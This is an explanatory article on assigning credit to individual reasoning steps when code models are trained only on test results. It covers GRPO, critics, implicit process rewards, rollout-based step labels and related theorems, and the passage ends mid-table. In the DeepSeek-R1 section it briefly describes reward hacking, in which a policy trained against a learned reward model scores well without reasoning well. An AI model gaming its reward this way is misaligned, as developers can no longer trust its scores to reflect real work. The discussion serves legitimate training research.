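# Step-level credit in code reasoning when only the final program can be tested

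## What a test run says about a chain of reasoning

Step-level credit assignment means working out how much each step in a chain of reasoning contributed to the final result. The problem arises in code generation because language models now usually reason through a programming problem in ordinary sentences before writing the program. A computer then runs the program on a set of tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. This shows whether the program passes or fails, but nothing checks the reasoning.

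Developers use test results to train models, and they could train more precisely if they knew which steps helped or hurt. People who oversee a model also need to know about its steps, because a program that works for the wrong reasons may fail on the next input. Researchers have proposed four approaches: learn from final results alone, score each step by how often it leads to success, use the program itself to locate the fault, or have a person or another model read the steps.

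### The window example

Take the following problem. Given a list of integers and a number k, find the length of the longest contiguous block whose sum is at most k. Suppose a model answers in five steps:

1. It restates the task correctly.
2. It chooses a method: keep a window on the list, and move its left and right ends rightwards (programmers call this a two-pointer window).
3. It reasons that extending the window can only raise the sum, so that whenever the sum exceeds k, the program should drop numbers from the left.
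4. It updates the best length found so far after each move.
5. It writes code that follows the plan faithfully.

The claim in step 3 is false if the list contains negative numbers. On the list [5, -4, 1] with k = 2, the program reads the 5 and drops it because the sum is too high. It then reads -4 and 1 and returns 2. The correct answer is 3, because the whole list adds up to 2. On [1, 1, 3] with the same k, the program correctly returns 2 and passes.

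Software engineers have separate words for the stages of such a mishap. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding bugs, takes its definitions from an engineering standard. A fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in the program. An error is an incorrect state while the program runs, and a failure is an observable wrong output. In the example, the fault is the rule for dropping numbers from the left. The error occurs when the program discards the 5, because the longest block starts there, and the failure is the returned 2. On [1, 1, 3], the program also applies the faulty rule when it reaches the 3, but no error follows. Reasoning adds an earlier stage, the sentence that led the model to write the faulty rule.

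A *step* is any unit of a solution that could receive its own label: a sentence of reasoning, a line of code, a function, or an action by an agent. A *prefix* is the problem together with all steps up to a given point. Research on mathematical reasoning has a standard way to pose the task of finding a bad step. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of worked solutions, requires a model to identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. It stops at the earliest error because whether later steps count as correct becomes debatable. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not help solve the problem. Steps 4 and 5 of the window solution are likewise valid but build on an earlier error. The bookkeeping is correct for whatever window the program holds, and the code does what the plan requires.

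### Rewards, values and advantages

Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train models on test results. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) or next steps. A *rollout* is a full completion that the policy samples from a given prefix and that is then tested. Developers often report progress as *pass@1*, the share of problems the model solves with one sampled program per problem.

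An *outcome reward* depends only on the finished program. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest kind, which is 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) bases the reward on the share of tests passed, but gives no reward to programs that break certain structural rules. *Process supervision* instead attaches a label or reward to each step. Some developers train a separate model to predict these scores, either a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step, or an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which gives the whole solution one score.

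Two further quantities make the idea of credit exact. The *value* of a prefix, v(s), is the final reward that the policy can expect if it carries on from there. The *advantage* of a step is the change in expected reward that the step causes. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition,

$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s),$$

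where q(s,a) is the expected reward after adding step a to prefix s. When the only reward comes at the end, this is simply the value after the step minus the value before it. For the window solution the figures might look like this (they are invented for illustration):

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the task | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Choose the window | 0.25 | 0.10 | -0.15 |
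| 3. Claim that the sum can only rise | 0.10 | 0.02 | -0.08 |
| 4. Update the best length | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5. Write the code | 0.02 | 0 | -0.02 |

The five advantages add up to -0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.25. The intermediate values always cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. A test run on the finished program supplies only the final 0. The developer has to estimate the values in between, for instance by sampling many rollouts from each prefix and counting the passes (a Monte Carlo estimate).

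### Why a failure does not locate the fault

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the usual entropy formula. Each result yields a full bit if the policy passes half the time, about 0.81 bits if it passes two times in eight, and about 0.54 if it passes once in eight. In a five-step chain, identifying the first wrong step, or reporting that there is none, means choosing among six answers, which takes about 2.6 bits if all six are equally likely beforehand. A failure rules out only the answer that every step was right, assuming the tests themselves are correct. Choosing among the remaining five takes another 2.3 bits.

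This shortage of information affects training as a whole. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on cheaper ways to adjust models, estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is. In supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce given text, the information grows with the number of tokens. For episodes of thousands of tokens, the company estimates that a model absorbs about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

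Running the program again does not help, because the window program is deterministic and [5, -4, 1] will give 2 every time. New tests do add information, and three of them could in principle provide more than 2.6 bits, but that information is about inputs. If a developer runs the program on a hundred more lists, it will pass on every list without negative numbers and fail on some of the others. The developer will then suspect that negative numbers are the problem, but will have to read the steps to trace it to step 3.

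No number of tests would be enough to locate the first wrong step, because chains of reasoning that go wrong at different steps can end in the same program. In one chain, the model misreads the task at step 1 as being about positive integers, and under that reading its window and its claim about sums are both right. In another, the model works out a correct method but then writes the ordinary window program at step 5. Both chains end in exactly the same program as the original, where the first wrong step is step 2 or 3. Since test results depend only on the program, all three chains will get identical results on every possible input. This is a more serious obstacle than the count of bits, which more tests could overcome.

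Reading the original chain does not fully settle which step is to blame either. Step 3 contains the false statement, but step 2 commits the model to a plain window, which cannot solve the problem when negative numbers occur. A repair can change either step. A programmer can keep two pointers and replace the reasoning in step 3, moving the pointers over running totals and comparing the highest total so far on the left with the lowest total still to come on the right. Or the programmer can change step 2 by abandoning the window and checking every block, which is slower but also correct.

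The same is true of bugs in real software. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), a study of automated program repair, found that successful repairs of the same bug can change different places, so a single reference patch does not capture all the valid locations. Many repairs also add lines where the old program had none, as 262 of 500 patches did in one set and 543 of 854 did in another. Reasoning can also lack a necessary step. The real flaw in the window solution is arguably a missing check on whether the list may contain negative numbers, which labels on the five existing steps cannot record.

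Sometimes a program fails because of a fault in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, studied the reasoning behind failed programs and traced 53.6% of the quality problems in that reasoning to the prompt, mostly to unclear requirements or missing context. In one of their examples, the task is to remove the trailing path separator from each string in a list, but the prompt doesn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. Removing both is a reasonable reading, but the program will fail if the tests expect one to remain.

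Agents, which act on files, websites and other software over many turns, face a further difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that the text, the action and the result may not be enough to tell whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent flips a fair, hidden coin, acts on heads and holds back on tails, and every recorded run succeeds. Perhaps the heads runs would have failed without the action and the tails runs would have succeeded with it, in which case the action raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. Or perhaps the heads runs would have succeeded anyway and the action would have ruined the tails runs, in which case it lowers the rate from 100% to 50%. The records are the same in both cases. Zhang also proves that a fair comparison is possible if the experimenter can restore the exact situation before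 the action and try an alternative, which is easier for a page of reasoning than for a live website.

### Wrong steps that pass and sound steps that fail

The window solution passes on [1, 1, 3] and would pass on any list without negative numbers. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar case from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. In a task about perfect squares, the model's reasoning ignored negative numbers. Its program passed the basic tests but failed the stricter ones in an extended version of the benchmark.

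Conversely, a model may plan a correct solution to the block problem but fail every test because it forgets to import a library. Fan and colleagues list missing imports among their examples of good reasoning followed by a coding slip. They call the two mismatches together the "Reasoning-Implementation Gap", and judge from a manual analysis that the gap is small but important.

Zhang and colleagues provide counts. They collected 1,023 programs, with the reasoning behind them, from three models on tasks drawn from real software projects, and had people judge the reasoning. Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with flawed reasoning. Of the 813 that failed, 56 came with correct reasoning. Seen from the other side, 241 chains of reasoning were correct and 56 of them, or 23%, still led to a failing program. (The text of the study gives 18.5%, which does not match its own counts.)

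These figures probably understate the mismatch. For the failed programs, the judges could see the reference solution and the error messages. On one of the two benchmarks, they judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correct for all 70 programs that passed and flawed for all 160 that failed. Such perfect agreement suggests that the test results influenced their judgments of the reasoning. The models date from around the start of 2025, so the rates may well differ for current models.

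Dai and colleagues are less worried about wrong solutions that pass. They argue that programming problems usually come with several tests, so incorrect code is unlikely to pass them all, and checking the intermediate steps matters less than it does in mathematics. How far this holds depends on the tests. The window program would pass a thousand tests on lists of positive numbers but fails on the single list [5, -4, 1]. The argument is also about incorrect code, so it has little bearing on correct code that a model reached through a false statement.

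### How GRPO spreads one result over every token

Many developers train on test results with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, the policy writes a group of G solutions, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

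The left-hand side is the advantage of token t in solution i. The right-hand side does not depend on t, so every token in a solution gets the same advantage. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate the value at each token, which takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO uses the group average instead.

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the block problem and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and a failing one gets -0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58.

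| Solutions in the group | Number | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, code that checks every block | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| False remark that all numbers are positive, code that checks every block | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| The window solution | 4 | 0 | -0.58 |
| Sound reasoning, missing import | 2 | 0 | -0.58 |

The training update then uses the advantage as a multiplier. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. The correct restatement of the task in the window solution therefore gets the same negative advantage as the false claim about sums. In the two solutions with a missing import, every sentence of sound reasoning is penalized as much as the faulty code. The false remark that all numbers are positive becomes more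 likely because the program that followed it happened to pass.

Tokens that receive equal pushes can still change in probability by different amounts. The size of the change also depends on how the model's parameters affect each token, and the full method corrects for differences between the old and new policy and caps large updates. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that the correction and the cap can make the update vary from token to token, but that this variation does not reflect how much each action contributed to the result.

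Mishra and colleagues prove that the uniform credit follows from the set-up. If the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every position in a solution. GRPO subtracts the same baseline from it everywhere. That baseline is the group average, which estimates the value before any of the solution is written, and GRPO has no estimate of the value at any later point. In the window solution, every token therefore gets an advantage of -0.25 before division by the standard deviation, whereas the step advantages in the earlier table ranged from 0 to -0.15. *TACO* (2026) describes how, in agents that call software tools, a correct first call is penalized whenever a later call makes the answer wrong.

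Rewarding the share of tests passed does not solve the problem. Suppose the two passing solutions score 1, the four window solutions score 0.9 because they fail only one test in ten, and the two with missing imports score 0. The mean is 0.7. Kumar and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so each window solution has an advantage of +0.2. Training now makes the false claim in step 3 more likely.

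Kumar and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because failed programs increasingly run without crashing and contain one subtle mistake in otherwise good code. About 35% of the samples in their training runs had a sound structure and failed only on logic. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the problem worse, because it enlarges advantages when nearly all solutions pass or nearly all fail (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If seven of the eight solutions pass and one window solution fails, every token of that solution gets an advantage of -2.65, including the tokens of its sound steps. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

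Comparing solutions within a group partly protects sound steps. Mishra and colleagues show that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight solutions opened with the same word-for-word restatement of the task, the upward and downward pushes on those words would therefore cancel out (exactly, if the solutions were equally long). When the wording differs, the pushes cancel only partly, and a correct sentence that appears only in failed solutions becomes less likely.

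## The case for learning from final results alone

Defenders of outcome rewards argue that training can credit the right steps without step labels. GRPO penalizes every sentence of a failed solution, including the sound ones, but training uses a very large number of solutions, and a sound step appears in passing solutions more often than a false one does. Over many samples, the undeserved rewards and penalties cancel out while the deserved ones add up.

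### Credit as an average over many samples

A standard result in reinforcement learning makes this argument exact. Let a_t be the step at position t, s_t the prefix before it, R the final reward, and b a fixed baseline, such as the policy's average reward on the problem. Averaged over solutions that the policy π writes,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R-b)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

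The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a step more likely. On the left, every step in a solution has the same multiplier, as in training on final results. On the right, each step has its own advantage. Since the two sides are equal, outcome rewards push the policy in the right direction on average, and step-level credit can only reduce the noise. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its cap on large updates disturb the equality somewhat.)

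The noise can still be large. In the invented figures for the window solution, the false claim in step 3 lowers the chance of passing from 10% to 2%. Distinguishing these rates by two standard errors takes about 70 rollouts with the claim and 70 without it. No developer collects that many for every sentence, but similar false claims appear in thousands of problems, and a model can generalize from one to the next.

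*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning, at least in a very simple model. The model is a one-layer linear transformer, and its artificial task is to follow a path through a graph, which it cannot do without intermediate steps. Training leads it to move along the graph one vertex at a time. The result requires enough easy examples that need few steps. With those, the model also learns to handle longer paths, but learning becomes infeasible as the easy examples' share of the training data vanishes. A programming model faces a similar constraint, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that all fail.

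The practical case rests largely on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, using rewards for correct answers in mathematics and passed tests in code. In its paper on the model, DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. And a policy trained against a learned reward model will find ways to score well without reasoning well (reward hacking), so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small for the extra computation. The company cautioned that its failure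 did not show the approach could not work.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, likewise attribute the limited use of learned process reward models in training to the cost of labels and to reward hacking. DeepSeek's objections apply most strongly to separately trained models of step quality. Developers can also get finer credit from the final results in three main ways.

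### Critics that predict the result early

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 method from which GRPO descends, uses a second model, the critic, to estimate the value of every prefix. If V is the critic's estimate, PPO usually computes the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big[V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big],$$

where the value after the last step is the actual test result. (This version leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the formula looks. At λ = 0, the credit for a step is just the change in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, the predictions in the middle cancel and the credit is the final result minus the prediction before the step.

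Suppose a critic has learned the invented values for the window solution exactly. At λ = 0, the correct restatement in step 1 gets 0 and the false claim in step 3 gets -0.08. At λ = 1, step 1 gets -0.25, as in GRPO, and step 3 gets -0.10. The lower setting is more precise, but it relies entirely on the critic, which learns only from final results and may be wrong. The higher setting relies more on the test result and is noisier.

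*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied a critic to program synthesis before models commonly reasoned at length. Its reward has four levels: -1 if the program does not compile, -0.6 if it crashes, -0.3 if it fails a test, and +1 if it passes them all. The critic reads the problem and the program and learns to predict which of the four results occurred. CodeRL weights each token's share of the update by the probability the critic gives to the true result at that token. If a program crashed, the tokens where the critic was more confident of a crash therefore receive more of the blame. The weights cover only code tokens, and they show where the critic could predict the result, which may be some way after the actual mistake.

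### Shared openings in a GRPO group

GRPO has no critic, but Sullivan and Koller prove that it implicitly rewards any opening tokens that several solutions in a group share. The model's update for those tokens is the sum of the updates from each of these solutions. This sum is the same as if GRPO had given the shared opening its own reward, equal to the solutions' average final reward. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value, which some developers compute deliberately to label steps.

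Two of the eight solutions to the block problem in the previous section pass. Suppose all eight begin with the same restatement of the task. Four then continue with the same sentence proposing the window, and the other four with the same sentence proposing to check every block.

| Shared text | Solutions | Average reward | Effective advantage per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the task | 8 | 0.25 | 0 |
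| "Keep a window" | 4 | 0 | -0.58 |
| "Check every block" | 4 | 0.5 | +0.58 |

Without any step labels, training leaves the restatement as likely as before, makes the window less likely and makes the sound plan more likely, even though half the solutions with the sound plan failed because of a missing import.

The method gives the same credit to every step of a solution after the last point where solutions in the group diverge. In the four window solutions, the false claim about sums and the correct bookkeeping both still get -0.58. The false remark that all numbers are positive, which occurs in one passing solution, still gets +1.73. GRPO also compares every opening with the average for the whole group, so a good step that follows a bad one is penalized too. The next table compares the methods on the window solution, before any division by the standard deviation.

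| Step | GRPO, no shared text | GRPO, shared openings | Exact critic, λ = 1 | Exact critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the task | -0.25 | 0 | -0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Choose the window | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.15 |
| 3. Claim that the sum can only rise | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.10 | -0.08 |
| 4. Update the best length | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.02 | 0 |
| 5. Write the code | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.02 | -0.02 |

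How much this helps depends on how much text the solutions share. Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and examined the groups of solutions it produced. With six solutions per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups lacked the kind of overlap that creates step rewards, and with 36 per group none of 1,100 did. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a group counts if just two of its solutions share one more word than the rest. The share of each solution that overlapped with another is more informative, and it rose sharply during training as the model's solutions became more alike. Longer chains of reasoning for programs may well diverge earlier than these solutions did. The proof also assumes that every token in a group has equal weight and that the model makes one update per batch of solutions.

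The same analysis also shows a weakness in GRPO, which can make the opening of the best solution less likely. If three of six solutions share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each, the opening averages 0.33. That is below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO discourages the opening. Because three solutions contain it, the effect is three times as strong as for text with the same average reward that occurs once.

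Sullivan and Koller tested this problem on a small task in which a model chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the paths that shared its first move earned -1, and all others earned 0.7. In the last 50 training steps, models trained with standard GRPO never took the best path, although they had found it earlier. When the researchers divided each step's contribution by the number of solutions that shared it, models took the best path about 75% of the time. Something similar could happen with the block problem. Comparing running totals is correct and fast, but if the policy usually makes a mistake in the code, training will steer it away from this method before it learns to write the code properly.

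### Step scores from a model trained on results

A third technique trains an outcome reward model in a form that also yields step scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues proposed it in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (2024). They begin with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference, and define the reward of a whole solution y as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

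where π_θ is the copy in training, π_ref is the reference and β is a scaling constant. Training adjusts π_θ so that r(y) is high for solutions with a correct final result and low for the rest. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms within a step gives that step's score.

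With β = 1, the five steps of the window solution might score 0, -0.3, -1.1, 0 and -0.2. The total is -1.6, which the usual conversion turns into a 17% chance of passing. The negative score for step 3 means the trained copy assigns the false claim a lower probability than the reference does.

Yuan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to take such scores seriously. They show that the running total up to any point equals a kind of average, weighted toward high rewards, of the reward that the trained copy assigns to the whole solution over the ways the reference model might continue. Each step score is therefore a change in predicted value, much like a critic's. However, training constrains only the total for each solution it uses. Unless the model learns from contrasting solutions that step 3 is the problem, it could put the -1.1 on step 2 instead and get the same total.

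*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), known as PRIME, uses these scores to train a policy on mathematics and code. PRIME keeps updating the reward model on new solutions and their final results while the policy trains. These updates need no step labels, which addresses DeepSeek's concern about retraining.

The technique has done poorly at finding errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it on a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the earliest wrong step. It scored 26.7 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions and 41.5 after 197,000. The same base model scored 63.8 with no further training when prompted to read and judge the steps. A released model from the PRIME project, also trained only on outcomes, scored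 34.5. The technique's step scores were slightly more useful for choosing among finished answers. With eight candidates per problem, the version trained on 197,000 solutions picked a correct answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a majority vote. The step scores may therefore still help training a little.

### A theorem that step rewards add little

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, provide the strongest theoretical support for relying on outcomes. They consider a developer who has a fixed set of recorded solutions, each with only a total reward. The developer fits a model r̂ that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the step rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. Half the data goes into this fit. The developer then uses r̂ to fill in step rewards for the other half, and runs any training method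 that needs them. Theorem 1 limits the harm that errors in r̂ can do. With probability at least 1 - δ, for every policy π,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}.$$

On the left, J(π) is the true expected reward of policy π, and J_r̂(π) is its expected reward according to the fitted model. On the right:

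- H is the number of steps in a solution.
- π_off is the policy that produced the recorded solutions, and |D_O| is the number of those solutions.
- |R| is the number of candidate reward models that the developer chooses from. One of them must be the true one.
- C_sa measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often π reaches a situation and takes an action and how often π_off does.
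- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The gap therefore shrinks as the data grows and depends on H only through a power. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from powers of H. They suggest that any advantage of step rewards in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

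Surprisingly, totals can be enough even though errors in the step rewards could cancel. For example, a model might overrate the first half of every solution and underrate the second half by the same amount. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation. If many beginnings lead to one situation and many endings follow it, errors that vary among the beginnings cannot cancel in every combination of beginning and ending, so some of the totals will be wrong.

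Language models rarely meet that condition. When a model writes text, its state is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that when the state contains all earlier text, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions, which can be far larger. If an improved policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 good steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution. Under the bound, training then requires about a million times as much data as it would if the two policies behaved alike. Even with perfect coverage, the required data grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for 20 steps.

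The theorem also does not guarantee that a fitted model will identify false steps. When a program is judged by tests, a developer can define the true reward as zero for every step except the last, whose reward is the test result. A fitted model that assigns the same rewards satisfies the theorem perfectly, but it gives the false claim in step 3 of the window solution a reward of 0. "Process supervision", as the theorem uses the term, would then mean observing four zeros and the test result, which provides no more information than the test result alone. The theorem does not compare test results with a person's judgment that step 3 is false.

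Finding a good policy and finding a fault are therefore separate problems. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on inspecting multi-stage processes, states that if the final result is the only signal, a test of whether a step was correct can work only if good and bad steps lead to different distributions of results. If a false remark about positive numbers leaves the pass rate unchanged, no amount of outcome data will show that it is false.

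The guarantee also applies only to data collected beforehand, whereas GRPO and PPO keep generating new solutions as the policy changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for that case when the problem has suitable coverage. It also proves that in some problems, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from feedback at every step. Together, these results show that outcome rewards can be enough under favorable conditions, but they don't show that programming by language models meets those conditions.

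### A theorem on the other side

A doctoral thesis arrives at what looks like the opposite conclusion. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers a learner that trains a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. The learner sees example chains with either a label for every step or only the final result. For chains of n steps and a chosen error rate η, Guo gives the ratio between the numbers of examples needed as

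$$\frac{T_{\mathrm{out}}(\eta)}{T_{\mathrm{proc}}(\eta)} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right),$$

where Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion. The formula n/ln n comes to about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The main assumption is that some models give the same final answers as each other but reason differently on the way, which is realistic for language models. If no such models exist, Guo finds that the advantage of step labels shrinks to a constant factor.

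The proof does not establish this ratio, so the figure of 6.7 is best treated as a conjecture. The theorem uses an upper limit on the verifier's error with step labels and a lower limit on its error without them. Dividing one by the other gives ln T / ln(T/n), where T is the number of examples and n is the number of steps in each. For 10,000 examples of 20 steps, that is about 1.5. The longer proof in the appendix is for a different ratio, and in some of its intermediate formulas, step labels require more examples than final results do.

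In Guo's experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many examples when it learned from final results alone as when it learned from step labels. The formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after a correction for mistakes in the step labels. But each step-labeled solution needed about 14 labels, so final results were roughly three times as efficient per label. In programming, obtaining a final result requires only a test run. The comparison therefore favors final results when problems with good tests are plentiful, and step labels when such problems are scarce.

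The theorem would not contradict Jia and colleagues even if the proof were sound. As Guo points out, their result holds only up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, and n/ln n is within such a factor. They also study how to learn a policy, while Guo studies how to learn a judge.

### Training a judge on results alone

Outcome rewards can also directly train a model to judge steps. In Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), Fan, Cong and colleagues give a model a problem and a solution it did not write. The model reasons about the solution in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final result is correct. Its reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and nobody checks the step labels. The researchers expected GRPO to reinforce careful checking of the steps, because it should make the predictions more accurate.

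In mathematics this worked well. After training on 3,200 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison rose from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench. A sister model trained for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), though below o1-mini (87.9). The gain depended on written reasoning, since the first model's score barely improved when it output only the labels. Two people with doctoral-level training checked 60 of the first model's judgments and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and had also explained the error correctly in 38 of those.

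The gains were smaller on a benchmark of agents that search, call software functions and serve customers. The share of cases in which a model found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45% and 49%. Fan, Cong and colleagues note that an agent may fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. They did not test programming.

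They use information theory to explain when the method should work:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the model's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model picked up on first reading the solution (R). The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the true result D after that first reading. The second is the entropy of the model's error rate P_e when it predicts the result, and the third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the step labels were known.

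The researchers use these terms to derive three ways the method can fail. The model may be able to guess the result at first sight without checking the steps, training may fail to make its predictions of the result accurate, or the result may depend only loosely on whether the steps are valid. They add a fourth way, in which a weak model has useful information but fails to turn it into sound step-by-step reasoning. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became steadily better at predicting results while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined, and a developer who watched only outcome accuracy would have missed the decline.

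The loose link between steps and results is a particular concern for code, given the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues counted. Their counts imply about 0.73 bits of uncertainty about whether a program passes, which falls to 0.34 bits once one knows whether the reasoning was correct. Even a perfect predictor of test results is therefore guaranteed to provide only about 0.39 bits of information about the reasoning, and less if the result is partly obvious at first sight. Labels for individual steps might tighten the link, especially if the code itself counts as a step.

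Ordinary training on results does not seem to make a model better at judging steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues got a better judge from outcome rewards only by training a 4-billion-parameter model to judge. When they trained the same model in the usual way, to solve mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, and on another it fell from 36.4% to 33.3%.

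## The case for scoring a step by how often it leads to success

Outcome rewards push a policy in the right direction on average, but it can take a very large number of solutions for the average to emerge. *InT* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in long reasoning, argues that when solutions run to hundreds of steps, the noise can overwhelm the signal and prevent meaningful progress. A developer can reduce the noise by directly measuring how often solutions succeed from a given step. Because a language model can continue a written solution from any point, the developer can cut the solution after each step, have a model finish it many times, and count how many of the finished programs pass. If the count is lower after a step than before it, that step probably did harm, and the developer can detect this without anyone reading the step.

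### From rollouts to labels

The procedure has four stages:

1. Cut a solution after step i and keep the prefix.
2. Sample N completions of that prefix. The model that writes them, the *completer*, need not be the model that wrote the steps.
3. Run every finished program on the tests.
4. Record c_i, the number of programs that pass, and repeat for the next step.

Developers turn these counts into labels in two ways. A *hard label* is 1 if any rollout passes and 0 if none does. A *soft label* is the share that pass:

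$$y_i^{\mathrm{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_i \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c_i = 0\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\mathrm{soft}} = \frac{c_i}{N}$$

The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value, with the completer as the policy.

Sampling rollouts for every new solution would be slow, so developers often train a process reward model to predict the labels. Let r_i be the model's score for step i, between 0 and 1, in a solution of K steps. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

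$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big],$$

which is lowest when each score equals its label. For a soft label of 0.5, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, while an overconfident score of 0.9 gives 1.20.

This example reuses the window solution, with eight rollouts per prefix and a completer stronger than the policy in the earlier tables. The rates are again invented for illustration.

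| Prefix ends after | Rollouts that pass | Hard label | Soft label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 5/8 | | | |
| 1. Restate the task | 6/8 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| 2. Choose the window | 4/8 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.25 |
| 3. Claim that the sum can only rise | 0/8 | 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 4. Update the best length | 0/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

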